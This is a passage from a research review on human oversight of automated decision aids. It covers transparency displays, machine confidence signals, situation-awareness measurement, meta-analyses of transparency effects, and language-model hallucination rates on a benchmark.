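In the vehicle task, the detailed display gives participants enough information to find every planted error. They may miss so many because they don't read the detail. If so, people should often leave the detail closed when they have the choice, and they should catch more errors when something makes them look harder. They should also catch fewer when the machine has a good record, because looking seems less worthwhile.

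Tatasciore and colleagues found that participants asked for the detailed display on only 39 percent of missions in their first experiment and 43 percent in the second, although it took no extra time and didn't clutter the screen. In the second experiment, 21 of the 88 participants never opened it. In a similar task, Loft and colleagues found that higher stakes led people to check more and catch more errors.

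The results on the machine's record also fit, though less firmly. With the fuller display, Gegoff and colleagues' participants rejected 76 percent of the wrong plans from the less reliable machine and 65 percent of those from the more reliable one. Harder missions cannot explain the difference, because the researchers found the same effects when they analysed only the three quarters of missions that were identical in both conditions. But the more reliable machine gave each person wrong advice on at most 12 missions, and the wider analysis did not clearly show that reliability mattered more with one display than with the other.

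People must use some of the detail, because it changes their hit rates. They may read the quick parts, such as the green borders and the "better" and "poorer" labels, and skip the numbers behind them. This would explain why Gegoff and colleagues' participants decided faster with more on the screen. The borders and labels are reliable only when the machine's figures are right, so someone who relies on them would accept good advice with more confidence but be no better protected from bad advice. The faster decisions don't prove that people skip the numbers, because a good graph can also save them arithmetic. Stowers and colleagues' participants, who had explanations partly in text, took longer.

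Another explanation is that detail makes a machine look competent, whatever the detail contains. People should then accept more of both good and bad advice, so the hit rate should rise, correct rejections should fall and d′ should not improve. They should also trust the machine more, and a graph of irrelevant numbers should persuade them as much as a useful one. Bhaskara and colleagues' 2021 result fits the prediction that people accept more wrong advice. In the convoy experiment, people who saw the report's age were more trusting and more easily misled than those who saw only a reason.

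However, detail often does not have this effect. Gegoff and colleagues' participants trusted the machine no more with the fuller display, and their correct rejections did not clearly fall. In the convoy experiment, the people who saw a reason without its age gave the lowest trust scores and caught the most errors. An impression of competence may explain why detail did harm in some cases, but it can't be the general rule. None of these experiments tested this explanation directly by showing people detail that looks impressive but is useless.

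The errors may also be hard to find even for someone who looks. If so, people should catch more of them when one comparison is enough, and asking for the detail should not help much when the comparison is laborious. This would explain much of the disagreement between the experiments. In the convoy task, the reason named one danger, which the participant had to match with one message. Mercado and colleagues' participants also had to compare the machine's reasons with outside information, and the reasons themselves were always accurate. In the Australian task, the detail itself contained the error, and a participant might have to compare three hazards with the graph, notice that a symbol was missing, and then recalculate the result.

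The people who chose when to see the detail provide some support for this. They asked for it mainly on missions they expected to be difficult, with an average difficulty rating of 5.5 out of 10, compared with 3.9 for the other missions. This suggests that they opened the display because they wanted help, not at random. Yet being able to choose made them no better at catching errors than having the detail all the time. Tatasciore and colleagues also mention unpublished data in which the detailed display helped people more if they were good at focusing on relevant information.

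People find more errors in the same kind of information when nobody has suggested an answer, so difficulty isn't the whole explanation either. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of extra information from the effect of a recommendation. People who received a recommendation were worse at spotting inaccurate information, and those who decided without one examined the detail more closely. The recommendation seems to give people a reason to stop looking. A designer could show the detail first and the recommendation afterwards, although this would lose some of the speed that makes a decision aid attractive.

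The evidence best fits a combination of two explanations, that people read the displays shallowly and that some errors take a lot of work to find. People use the parts of a display that take little effort, and these help them accept good advice. They catch bad advice when it conflicts with a single fact they already have, but miss it when they would have to check several figures. Gegoff and colleagues suggest tracking people's eyes, or covering each piece of information until they ask for it, to see what they read. If participants never looked at the wrong figure, designers would need to draw attention to it. If they looked at it and still accepted the plan, making it more prominent would do little, and designers would need to make the figures easier to compare.

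If software could compare the machine's figures with the map and highlight every discrepancy, it could usually correct the figures too, leaving the operator nothing to catch. Operators are most useful for catching errors that no program in the system can detect. For example, the machine might suggest a detour around fog because it never received a message that the fog had cleared. In both Mercado and colleagues' experiment and the first convoy experiment, people caught more errors of this kind when they saw the machine's reasons, but each participant encountered only three to six of them with a given display.

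## Does it help when the machine says how sure it is?

People miss many of a machine's errors because checking every recommendation takes a lot of work. A machine could reduce that work by showing its confidence, meaning its estimate of the chance that each recommendation is right. The operator would then know which recommendations to check.

### How a confidence signal should work

In the formula for when checking is worthwhile, lower confidence means a higher *p*, the chance that the machine is wrong, so a check prevents more harm on average. For the ferry company, a check costs 5, finds 80 percent of errors and prevents a loss of 100 whenever it finds one, so it is worthwhile if the chance of an error is above 6.25 percent. If the ferry displayed its confidence for each crossing, the operator could check whenever it fell below about 94 percent. They would check in fog, when confidence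 is 70 percent, but not in clear weather, when it is over 99 percent, even if they didn't know that fog affects this ferry.

The rule works only if the ferry's confidence tracks its accuracy. If the ferry displayed 95 percent in fog, where it was right only 70 percent of the time, the operator would skip the checks that mattered most. Displaying the ferry's average of 98 percent on every crossing would not show the operator which crossings to check.

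Even when a machine's stated confidence is accurate, an operator who sees "60 percent confident" has a reason to check but doesn't know where to look. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* distinguishes stated confidence from information about uncertain conditions, such as the fog warnings that Mercado and colleagues displayed. A warning that fog may slow a vehicle gives the operator something specific to check.

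### Pilots and icing

The best-known evidence in favour of confidence displays comes from aviation. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a moving simulator. A neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, helped them detect and deal with ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only how reliable the program was overall. The other half saw a continually updated display of its confidence. According to a presentation from NDIA, an American defence-industry association, the display showed the current level and how it had changed.

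The pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, and they estimated the program's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it didn't work. This last result suggests that the display not only helped them decide whether to accept advice but also made them more willing to reconsider afterwards.

However, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that many of the pilots said they rejected all low-confidence advice. This protected them from following wrong advice (misuse), but it also led them to reject some advice that was right (disuse).

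### The vehicle experiment

The 2024 experiment with 131 students tested both confidence information and a more detailed display. Each student completed 100 missions with the basic display and 100 with the detailed one. For 67 students, the screen also showed whether the Recommender was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in its advice. The other 64 did the same missions without this information.

The students learned in training that "somewhat confident" meant a 60 percent chance of being right and "highly confident" meant 90 percent, and both figures were accurate. In every 100 missions, the Recommender reported "somewhat confident" on 50 and got 30 of them right. It reported "highly confident" on the other 50 and got 45 right.

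The detailed display helped. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that sensitivity (d′) rose from 1.81 to 2.15 and that the time taken for correct decisions fell from 11.7 to 10.7 seconds. Students also found the work slightly easier and trusted the machine slightly more. The hit rate rose from about 0.86 to 0.91, while the correct rejection rate barely changed (0.72 to 0.73). Together, these changes amount to about four fewer mistakes per 100 missions.

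Confidence information made no overall difference. Students who had it accepted 89 percent of right advice and rejected 72 percent of wrong advice, compared with 88 and 73 percent for those who didn't. They had not ignored it, though, because they behaved differently at the two levels:

| | Somewhat confident | Highly confident |
|---|---|---|
| Advice that was right | 60% | 90% |
| Hit rate | 0.87 | 0.91 |
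| Correct rejection rate | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.87 | 1.80 |
| Bias (c) | −0.23 | −0.53 |
| Time for a correct decision | 12.0 seconds | 10.3 seconds |
| Workload, from 1 to 10 | 4.5 | 4.2 |

When the Recommender was only somewhat confident, students took longer and rejected more advice, both right and wrong. The small difference in their ability to tell right advice from wrong could be due to chance.

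The researchers had hoped that low confidence would prompt people to check the detailed display when it was most useful. If so, the detail should have helped most on missions where the Recommender was somewhat confident, but it helped about equally at both confidence levels. This may be partly because the researchers labelled missions at random, within the limits needed to make the 60 and 90 percent figures accurate, so low confidence had no connection with anything visible, such as a long route or heavy rain. A real machine might be unsure because its data are old, and an operator could learn to look for that.

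### Was there much to gain?

A shift in bias can reduce mistakes even if sensitivity stays the same. Let *a* be the share of advice that is right. For an operator who counts both kinds of mistake as equally bad, signal detection theory gives the best value of c as

c = ln[(1 − *a*)/*a*] / d′

With d′ at 1.85, the best c is about −0.22 when 60 percent of advice is right and −1.19 when 90 percent is right. The students' values were −0.23 and −0.53, so they were about as suspicious as they should have been when the Recommender was somewhat confident, and much too suspicious when it was highly confident. Pharmer and colleagues describe a similar pattern in earlier research, in which people rely more on a more reliable machine, but not as much as they should.

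Even students who used the signal perfectly would have gained little from it. An operator with the same d′ and the best possible c would choose correctly on about 86 percent of missions without confidence information and 88 percent with it. That prevents fewer than two mistakes in 100 missions, a difference that could easily go undetected in a comparison of 67 people with 64. The experiment is good evidence that the students gained little from the signal, but weaker evidence that confidence information is useless in general.

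The signal also had a drawback that the averages don't show. Students missed 36 percent of the Recommender's errors when it was highly confident, compared with 26 percent when it was somewhat confident. Confident errors were rare in this experiment, but a machine can be confident precisely because it has missed something, such as a kayak that the ferry's cameras didn't detect.

### Why did the pilots gain when the students didn't?

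The two machines were about equally accurate when their confidence was high, at 89 percent for the pilots' machine and 90 percent for the students'. When it was low, the pilots' machine was right only 25 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the students'.

If an operator has two options and the machine recommends one, rejecting its advice means choosing the other. A pilot who rejected all low-confidence advice would therefore be right 75 percent of the time without checking anything, but a student would be right only 40 percent of the time. If that student also accepted all high-confidence advice, they would be right on 65 percent of missions, compared with 75 percent for someone who ignored the confidence information and accepted everything.

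So the pilots' habit worked because of how the machine performed in that experiment. Advice that is wrong three times out of four is quite informative in a two-way choice, and designers who knew about the errors could reverse the recommendation and let the pilots accept it. Some of the display's benefit may have come from pilots reversing the advice themselves. If so, the display would help less with a better-designed machine.

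When the Recommender was only somewhat confident, the students' best response was to work out the answer themselves. In training, they chose the right vehicle on 82 to 84 percent of missions without any advice, which is better than they would have done by accepting or rejecting all of the Recommender's less confident advice. They were right on about 82 percent of missions with such advice, which suggests that they did work out the answers. But students without confidence information did just as well overall, presumably because they had up to 25 seconds for each mission and nothing else to do, so they were already checking most of the advice.

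The pilots also had to fly an aircraft. That difference may matter as much as the machines' accuracy, because a signal about when to check is most useful when people can't check everything.

### Graded alarms

Experiments with alarms support this idea. An ordinary alarm has two states, such as "ok" and "too high", and a graded alarm adds one between them, such as "potentially too high". Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk found in 2014 that people performed better with graded alarms. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* points out that in the studies that found a benefit, participants also had to do another task without the machine's help.

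The vehicle task shows why this could make such a difference. Suppose a student has time to work out only half the missions alone, gets 83 percent of those right, and accepts the Recommender's advice on the rest. Without confidence information, the student can't tell which half to check. The advice they accept is right 75 percent of the time, so their overall accuracy is 79 percent. With confidence information, they can check the missions where the Recommender is only somewhat confident and accept its advice on the others, where it is right 90 percent of the time. Their overall accuracy rises to 86.5 percent, which means seven or eight fewer mistakes per 100 missions.

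This assumes they are equally good at both kinds of mission and follow the rule exactly. The researchers suggested testing confidence information on people who have other work to do during the vehicle task, but the 2024 experiment did not test this.

Changing how a machine expresses its confidence seems less promising. Bartlett and McCarley asked people to judge whether pictures contained more blue or more orange dots, with help from an imperfect aid. The aid gave a number for the strength of the evidence in the 2017 study, and either odds, such as 39 to 1, or a percentage in the 2019 study. None of these formats helped people use the aid better, so the 2024 result probably did not occur just because students misunderstood the word "somewhat".

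### Explaining the method instead

In ship-collision experiments by Pharmer and colleagues, students used an aid called Caskade to help them steer away from another ship. The instructions taught them the nautical rule of turning right and passing behind the other ship. Turning left was sometimes better, but in a 2020 experiment by Wickens and colleagues, students often rejected Caskade's advice to do so. That version of Caskade based its advice only on how far apart the ships would pass and how much the turn would delay the journey.

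For their first experiment, Pharmer and colleagues added the rule to Caskade's calculations and told 72 new students about the change. These students followed 61 percent of its correct advice to turn left, compared with 48 percent in 2020. They also followed less of its wrong advice, 68 percent instead of 85 percent.

A likely reason is that the students stopped using the rule to mark down advice that already took it into account. But the researchers compared their students with those in an earlier experiment rather than with a control group, and they had changed both Caskade and the instructions. Each student also received only four wrong recommendations. It is unclear whether the ships passed at a safer distance, because Pharmer and colleagues report an improvement in the results section for this experiment but none in their general discussion.

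Pharmer and colleagues' second experiment had a proper comparison group. All 56 students knew what Caskade took into account, and half also saw its confidence as a percentage with each recommendation. The researchers made Caskade less accurate and less confident on harder problems, where turning left or right would bring the ships almost equally close.

| Problem | Displayed confidence | Advice that was right | Advice students followed |
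|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75–80% | 100% | 81% |
| Moderate | 70–74% | 73% | 73% |
| Hard | 65–69% | 59% | 64% |

The last column combines the two groups because the percentages made no clear difference. Students who saw them followed 75 percent of the advice to turn, and those who didn't followed 72 percent. When the advice was wrong, the figures were 61 and 51 percent. This difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that seeing the percentages helped students reject wrong advice.

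One explanation is that the displayed confidence varied too little. It was correctly lower on hard problems, but it varied by only 15 points, while accuracy varied by 41. All the wrong advice came on moderate and hard problems, so checking the easy ones wasted effort. But a student who took the displayed confidence literally would think advice was only about one and a half times as likely to be wrong on a hard problem as on an easy one.

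The percentages may also have added little to what students already knew. Students followed Caskade's advice less often as the problems got harder, whether or not they could see its confidence. Pharmer and colleagues think the students learned from feedback that Caskade was worse at hard problems. A confidence signal should be more useful when the machine has a weakness the operator can't see, such as a failing sensor.

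### Warnings at the moment of choice

People can also overlook an accurate figure that is always on the screen. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, analysed data from 116 people who flew a simulated drone along a road to look for potholes. At each checkpoint, they either used the drone's automatic inspection or examined a picture themselves. The automatic inspection was right 90 percent of the time in good weather but only 50 percent once a storm began, and a gauge on the screen showed the drop. People who examined the pictures themselves during the storm were right about 86 percent of the time.

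Participants who had only the gauge examined 15 percent of the pictures themselves in good weather and 22 percent in the storm, a difference that could be due to chance. Another group also saw the message "This choice might not be a good idea" if they kept choosing automatic inspection during the storm. The share of pictures they examined themselves rose from 17 percent in good weather to 63 percent in the storm. Other groups received a warning symbol, a falling tone or an animated drone with cartoon eyes instead of the message. They examined 37 to 42 percent of the pictures themselves during the storm.

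The message also raised sensitivity during the storm, from 0.38 with the gauge alone to 0.92. The share of correct inspections was 72 percent instead of 60, but this difference was not statistically significant. Okamura and Yamada suggest that the message worked better than the other warnings because it mentioned the choice people had to make.

In their experiment, the software issued warnings only during the storm, when the researchers had arranged for people to be better at the task than the drone, so obeying a warning was always a good idea. A machine in real use would have to estimate both its own accuracy and the operator's, and would sometimes warn people against relying on it when it was right. The experiment did not test what people do after a few such false warnings.

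This advantage is also relevant to the results with pilots. In both experiments, people could do well by following a simple rule, either rejecting low-confidence advice or switching to manual inspection after a warning. The students in the vehicle task had no such rule, because they still had to compare two vehicles once they knew that the Recommender was unsure.

### Language models that guess

A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, can produce an equally fluent answer whether or not it has the facts. It can state its confidence in words or as a percentage, but declining to answer is a simpler signal. This is useful if the model declines when it would otherwise be wrong.

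*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a language model test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often this happens. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, including those it declines or answers only in part. In autumn 2026, the lowest rates were 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11 percent for its Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis (2025) had reported 88 percent for Google's earlier Gemini 3 Pro. The firm has since removed some questions that had become too easy, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is very large.

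A model with a low hallucination rate does not necessarily answer more questions correctly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in the autumn 2026 results, with 68 percent of questions right. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 46, so it must have answered about 22 percent wrongly, which implies a hallucination rate of roughly 70 percent. The same arithmetic for Gemini 4 Carbon, which had a net score of 54, gives about 59 percent right and 5 percent wrong.

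A person reading an answer needs a different figure, which is how often the answers a model gives are wrong. Excluding partial answers, this was about 24 percent for Claude Fable 5.1 and 7 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon. Someone who can't check the answers may prefer Gemini 4 Carbon, even though they would have to look elsewhere for more than a third of the answers they need. If an unanswered question does no harm, Gemini 4 Carbon is the better choice when a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. These figures apply to the test's questions, and both models would make fewer errors on easier ones.

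Artificial Analysis (2025) attributes much of the guessing to tests that reward right answers without penalising wrong ones, so a guess can't lower a model's score. AA-Omniscience deducts as many points for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, so a model scores best by answering whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong.

Even that threshold may be too low for the person using the answer. A model that answered whenever its chance of being right was above 50 percent would do well on the test, but the ferry's operator needed 94 percent before it made sense to skip a check. The right threshold depends on how bad a mistake would be, which varies between users. Users can set their own thresholds if the model gives an accurate percentage with each answer, but not if it only answers or declines.

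## Do the benefits hold for trained operators and across studies?

Most participants in the experiments so far were students who had just learned the task. Trained operators might gain less from a detailed display because they already know how the machine works, or more because they can tell which details matter. The experiments also focused on whether people made the right decision, and few measured situation awareness, which displays built on the SAT model are supposed to improve.

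### Two ways to measure situation awareness

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley introduced in 1988, tests people in the middle of a task. Researchers freeze a simulation at a moment the operator can't predict, hide the screen and ask about each of the three levels of situation awareness. On the ferry, they might ask which boats are within 200 metres, which of them the ferry is steering around, and which will pass closest in the next minute. They compare the answers with the simulation's records.

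With the Situational Awareness Rating Technique (SART), people rate themselves after the task, commonly on ten items with seven-point scales. The items cover how much attention the situation demanded (demand), how much the person could give it (supply), and how well they understood it (understanding). The usual score is understanding − (demand − supply), so the ferry's operator gets a higher score on an easy crossing than on a hard one, even if they know no more about the easy one.

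SART's main weakness is that people can't report what they don't know they missed. An operator who has overlooked a kayak has no reason to rate their awareness low. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a survey of 14 earlier reviews, found that self-ratings often don't match people's answers to direct questions, and may reflect confidence and workload instead. People who have just done well also tend to rate their awareness higher.

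SAGAT has different limits because it measures only what researchers think to ask about and works only in tasks they can pause. Operators who expect questions may study the screen more carefully than usual. The convoy experiment showed that people who answer these questions well may still accept wrong suggestions.

*Measuring Situation Awareness* nevertheless recommends SAGAT as the best current choice among 38 tools. The paper's comparison of self-ratings with direct questions comes entirely from a 2020 review by Endsley, who invented SAGAT. The criticism of self-ratings is still plausible, but an independent comparison would strengthen it.

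Whether an experiment finds a benefit can depend on how it measures situation awareness. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) describes an experiment in which people planned missions for a helicopter working with uncrewed aircraft. A more transparent display improved their SAGAT scores but not their SART scores, so the experiment would have shown no improvement in situation awareness if it had used only SART.

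### Army aviators

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, 2025) tested 24 US Army aviators who had flown about 2,590 hours on average. The aviators did four jobs at once on a desktop computer. They kept a drifting circle on a target, responded to warning lights, retuned radios when they heard their call sign, and kept two fuel tanks near the right level.

Software could take over any of these jobs, but it made mistakes. It estimated the aviator's workload from the jobs in progress, then searched for a job to take over when the workload was too high or to hand back when it was too low. With the transparent display, an extra panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds at which the software would act. With the opaque display, aviators saw only a switch for each job.

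The experiment also varied who made the final decision. In voluntary handoffs, the software suggested a change by colouring a switch, and the aviator decided whether to accept it. In forced handoffs, the software made the change itself. Each aviator spent ten minutes with each of the four combinations. The researchers froze each session to ask SAGAT questions and gave the aviators SART and a workload questionnaire afterwards.

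The report concludes that transparent displays increased workload and reduced situation awareness, and it recommends opaque displays with voluntary handoffs as the default. However, its own averages contradict much of the case against transparency:

| Measure | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception (SAGAT, 0 to 1) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
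| Comprehension (SAGAT, 0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection (SAGAT, 0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Understanding (SART, 1 to 7) | 4.5 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Efficiency at doing several jobs | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning-light score | 64 | 67 | 68 | 67 |
| Radio score | 48 | 62 | 41 | 77 |
| Workload questionnaire (0 to 100) | 61 | 62 | 62 | 60 |

Projection scores were about twice as high with the transparent display, although the report says projection was better with the opaque display. With the transparent display, aviators also combined their jobs more efficiently and handled the warning lights slightly better. Only comprehension was clearly better with the opaque display. The differences in SART and workload questionnaire scores could be due to chance.

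The analysis may explain the contradiction. Vogl and colleagues reversed the signs of the performance scores so that higher numbers would mean a heavier workload, and may then have misread the direction of the result. Their main test also combined ten measures, so it could show that the two displays differed without showing which was better. Unless the published averages are wrong, the experiment is weak support for hiding information from pilots. It doesn't isolate the effect of transparency either, because the extra panel also let aviators adjust how the software made its decisions.

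The report's conclusions about handoffs fit its averages better. With voluntary handoffs, comprehension averaged 0.84 instead of 0.64, and radio scores averaged 69 instead of 44. Part of the gain in comprehension may have come from a SAGAT question that asked which jobs the software had recently taken over. Aviators who had made the handoffs themselves would have found this easier to remember.

After voluntary handoffs, aviators also spent less time looking at the fuel job while the software was running it. The researchers interpret this as greater trust, but the aviators' answers to a trust questionnaire did not differ clearly. Looking away could also reflect complacency rather than calibrated trust, since the software was designed to score only about 80 percent on this job.

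The aviators were professionals, but they had not trained for this job. Jamieson and Skraaning raise a similar problem with Onnasch and colleagues' 2014 review of how people perform with machines. Only four of its 18 studies included anyone other than students, and one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise.

### Ship navigators

One experiment came closer to navigators' real work. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness* (2024), van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret what a machine for avoiding collisions and groundings was doing in 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex. Four versions of the display differed in how much they showed of the machine's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs.

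More transparent displays improved the navigators' situation awareness without adding to their workload. Complex traffic made the task harder with every display, but it reduced comprehension only when the display was less transparent. This is encouraging because operators most need to understand a machine's reasoning in complex traffic.

However, some of the improvement in comprehension is to be expected, because the display stated the reasoning that researchers then asked about. To benefit from the display at sea, navigators would also have to notice when the machine's reasoning was wrong and do something about it. The experiment did not test whether they could prevent a collision.

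Navigators also took longer to understand the machine's decisions and plans when the display showed its reasoning. A few extra seconds would matter little on a ship far from other vessels, but they could matter a great deal to the ferry's operator with 20 seconds left to stop before reaching a yacht. Van de Merwe and colleagues therefore warn designers to be careful in applications where time is short.

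### Nuclear control rooms

Some of the most realistic experiments took place in a simulator of an entire nuclear power plant. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three studies with licensed operating crews. Machines controlled or protected individual parts of the plant in the first two studies, and a machine carried out whole procedures in the third.

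In the first two experiments, the researchers put information about each machine's activity next to the relevant component on the operators' screens. They also provided detailed displays for some controllers, and spoken messages. According to van de Merwe and colleagues' 2022 review, crews with the more transparent displays responded faster to problems, noticed more changes in the plant that needed attention, met more of their goals, and found the work less complex.

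Situation awareness did not always improve with performance. In the first experiment, the displays and messages identified what had failed but not why, and the crews' SART scores did not change. In the second, their scores rose when spoken messages also gave the cause. The first result shows that a display can help people do their job without making them feel better informed.

The benefits disappeared in the third experiment, in which a machine started up the plant from cold. Extra screens showed the machine's current step, alerts, and upcoming and completed actions. Crews with these screens were no more aware of the situation and met no more of their goals than crews without them. They also noticed fewer problems in the plant and checked its condition less often.

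One explanation is that transparency suits simple machines better than those that run a whole procedure, and Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution about extending the principle to these more complex machines. Another explanation is that the new screens were in the wrong place. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that crews struggled to watch both the machine and the plant, and that separate screens drew their attention away from the plant.

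The third experiment cannot settle this, because it changed both the machine and the location of the information. A useful follow-up would keep the same procedure-running machine but show its activity on the main plant screens for half the crews. If those crews did better than the others, the location would be at least part of the problem. If they did no better, the problem would more likely be the difficulty of supervising a machine that does so much.

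### Why do the reviews disagree?

Reviews of this research disagree on whether transparency generally works. Van de Merwe and colleagues searched for experiments in fields where mistakes can be dangerous and found 17 published by the start of 2021, about half of them military. Nine measured situation awareness, and each comparison found either an improvement or no effect. Only two experiments recorded a heavier workload. The reviewers concluded that transparency was promising.

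Their review sorted results into improvements, declines and no change. This is useful for finding patterns, but it doesn't show how large an effect is, and an experiment with ten people can count as much as one with 176. The reviewers couldn't do more because the experiments reported their statistics too inconsistently.

Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) went further in *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*, combining effect sizes from a much larger set of 81 studies. According to Pharmer and colleagues, the meta-analysis found that transparency had a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed, improved situation awareness, and made people depend more on the machine.

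Rajabiyazdi (2023) used a stricter method in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making* and reached a much less favourable result. Rajabiyazdi found 46 suitable experiments, 30 of which measured task performance, but combined the results of only ten. The combined results did not support the conclusion that transparency improves task performance on average, but they did not show that it has no effect either.

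Study selection probably explains part of the disagreement. Rajabiyazdi limited the analysis to closely matched comparisons, such as a display that disclosed one type of information about a machine against one that didn't. Many experiments did not fit these comparisons or had not reported the necessary data. Leaving them out makes the average easier to interpret, but the ten that remain may not be typical of the 30. A larger, less selective collection can produce an average that is harder to interpret because it combines the effects of displays that have little in common.

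Rajabiyazdi's analysis emphasised task performance, whereas Sargent and colleagues reported accuracy, speed and dependence separately. Greater accuracy and greater dependence may be partly the same effect, because people make fewer mistakes if they agree more often with a machine that is usually right.

Variation between experiments matters too. Suppose that transparent displays improve performance by 0.3 standard deviations on average, but that the true effect varies from one setting to another with a standard deviation of 0.5. Suppose also that each experiment measures its own effect with a standard error of 0.3. With *k* experiments, the standard error of the average is

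√[(0.5² + 0.3²) / *k*].

With ten experiments, the range for the average would typically be −0.06 to 0.66, so researchers could not rule out zero. With 81 experiments, it would be 0.17 to 0.43, which is a clear benefit. Two groups of researchers could therefore reach different conclusions even if they sampled experiments from the same population.

This cannot be the whole explanation. If the true average effect were large, by convention about 0.8 standard deviations, and the variation were the same as before, ten experiments would usually be enough to detect it. So either the effects vary much more than in this example, or the two analyses differ in what they selected and measured.

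Even a clear average benefit would not guarantee that the next display will work. In the example, the true effect would be negative in about 27 percent of settings, and combining more experiments would not change that. This supports Rajabiyazdi's broader conclusion that there is little evidence for transparency as a general principle. A designer should give more weight to experiments that resemble the planned system than to the average of all experiments.

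Few such experiments have tested trained operators. Of the 17 in van de Merwe and colleagues' review, 12 used people without relevant expertise. Four used experts, but in two of those the experts were car drivers. Only one of the ten experiments Rajabiyazdi examined appears to have required a high level of skill.

If researchers are less likely to publish experiments in which a display made no difference, averages of published results will overstate the benefit. Rajabiyazdi had not yet checked for this bias in 2023, so even the less favourable analysis could be too optimistic.

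### Does better awareness lead to better performance?

Designers hope that a display that improves situation awareness will also help people do their job. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2021) combined 678 results from 77 papers to test how closely situation awareness and performance are related. The average correlation was 0.26, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

If both awareness and performance follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.26 means that a person with above-average awareness has about a 58 percent chance of above-average performance, compared with 42 percent for someone with below-average awareness. The plausible range for individual results was very wide, from −0.15 to 0.60. At the lower end, people with better awareness would tend to perform slightly worse. At the upper end, a person with above-average awareness would have about a 70 percent chance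 of above-average performance.

A newer meta-analysis, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), combined 265 results from 87 studies and found a moderate positive association between situation awareness and task performance. This sounds more favourable, but part of the difference may be wording, since researchers commonly call a correlation of 0.3 medium and 0.26 is not far below that.

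Bakdash and colleagues conclude that improving awareness may not improve performance by a useful amount, and that theories of situation awareness may need revision. Defenders of those theories could point out that random error in two measures makes the correlation between them look weaker than it is. If the awareness measures had a reliability of 0.6 and the performance measures 0.8, an observed correlation of 0.26 would correspond to a true one of 0.26 / √(0.6 × 0.8), or about 0.38. Even that correlation would leave most of the variation in performance unexplained.

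The correlation may also be low because researchers ask about too many things. An operator who knows the positions of nine boats but misses a tenth on a collision course would score 90 percent on a question about boats and still have an accident. If this is the main problem, awareness should predict performance better when the questions cover only the facts a decision depends on. A correlation that stayed low even then would be stronger evidence against the theories.

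Neither meta-analysis shows that raising a person's awareness causes them to perform better. Experienced people may be both more aware and better at the job, so a display could give a novice the same information without the same skill. Recent success also affects how people rate their own awareness, which can distort the correlation between awareness and performance.

Experiments that vary the display and measure both situation awareness and performance provide more direct evidence, but few exist. Only five of the 17 studies in van de Merwe and colleagues' 2022 review measured situation awareness, workload and performance together. In three, at least some transparent displays improved performance while awareness improved or stayed the same. The other two found no improvement in awareness or performance.

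### Which tasks benefit most?

The same review divides its experiments by what people had to do, which explains some of the mixed results:

| Task | Experiments | Performance with more transparency | Situation awareness | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a machine's proposals | 6 | Usually more accurate decisions, but mixed effects on speed | One experiment, in which two measures disagreed | No change |
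| Supervising a machine and stepping in | 5 | Mostly better, but worse in the third nuclear experiment | Better or no change | Mostly lower or no change |
| Monitoring only | 6 | One experiment, with no effect | Mixed | Mixed |

The evidence that more transparent displays help is strongest for deciding whether to accept a machine's proposals. In three of these experiments, people with more transparent displays were better at both accepting correct proposals and rejecting wrong ones, while one experiment found no effect. The benefit for rejecting wrong proposals is less certain, because participants in the later Australian experiments mainly got better at accepting correct ones.

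In one experiment in this group, airline pilots worked on the ground to help divert aircraft that could not land at their planned airport, and a planning machine recommended alternatives. The pilots did less to verify the machine's plans when it was more transparent. This could mean that the display had already given them the information they needed, or that it had made the plans look sound enough not to check. Researchers would need to include a deliberately flawed plan to find out which.

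The evidence for supervising is moderately good and includes the licensed nuclear crews. The evidence is stronger for machines that handle one part of a job than for those that run most of it. This is a problem for designers, because operators need the most help with machines that leave them little to do.

The evidence is weakest for passive monitoring, largely because researchers rarely gave people anything to do. In two of the experiments, participants watched a self-driving car and never had to take over. Such experiments can measure what people understood or how hard they felt they were working, but not whether they would have intervened in time, which the drivers in both BlueCruise crashes failed to do.

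## Do people take more care when more is at stake?

An operator should check a machine's output more often when a mistake would do more harm, but people don't always do this. The drivers in both BlueCruise crashes were risking their own lives when they stopped paying attention to the road. Researchers have tested how people respond to higher stakes by changing how much participants could lose, usually by a few dollars. Their results conflict, partly because people can consider a task risky but the machine fairly safe, or the reverse.

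### Situational and relational risk

Stuck, Tomlinson and Walker (2022), in *The importance of incorporating risk into human-automation trust*, distinguish two risks that a person may perceive: situational risk, which comes from the task and its setting, and relational risk, which comes from depending on a particular machine.

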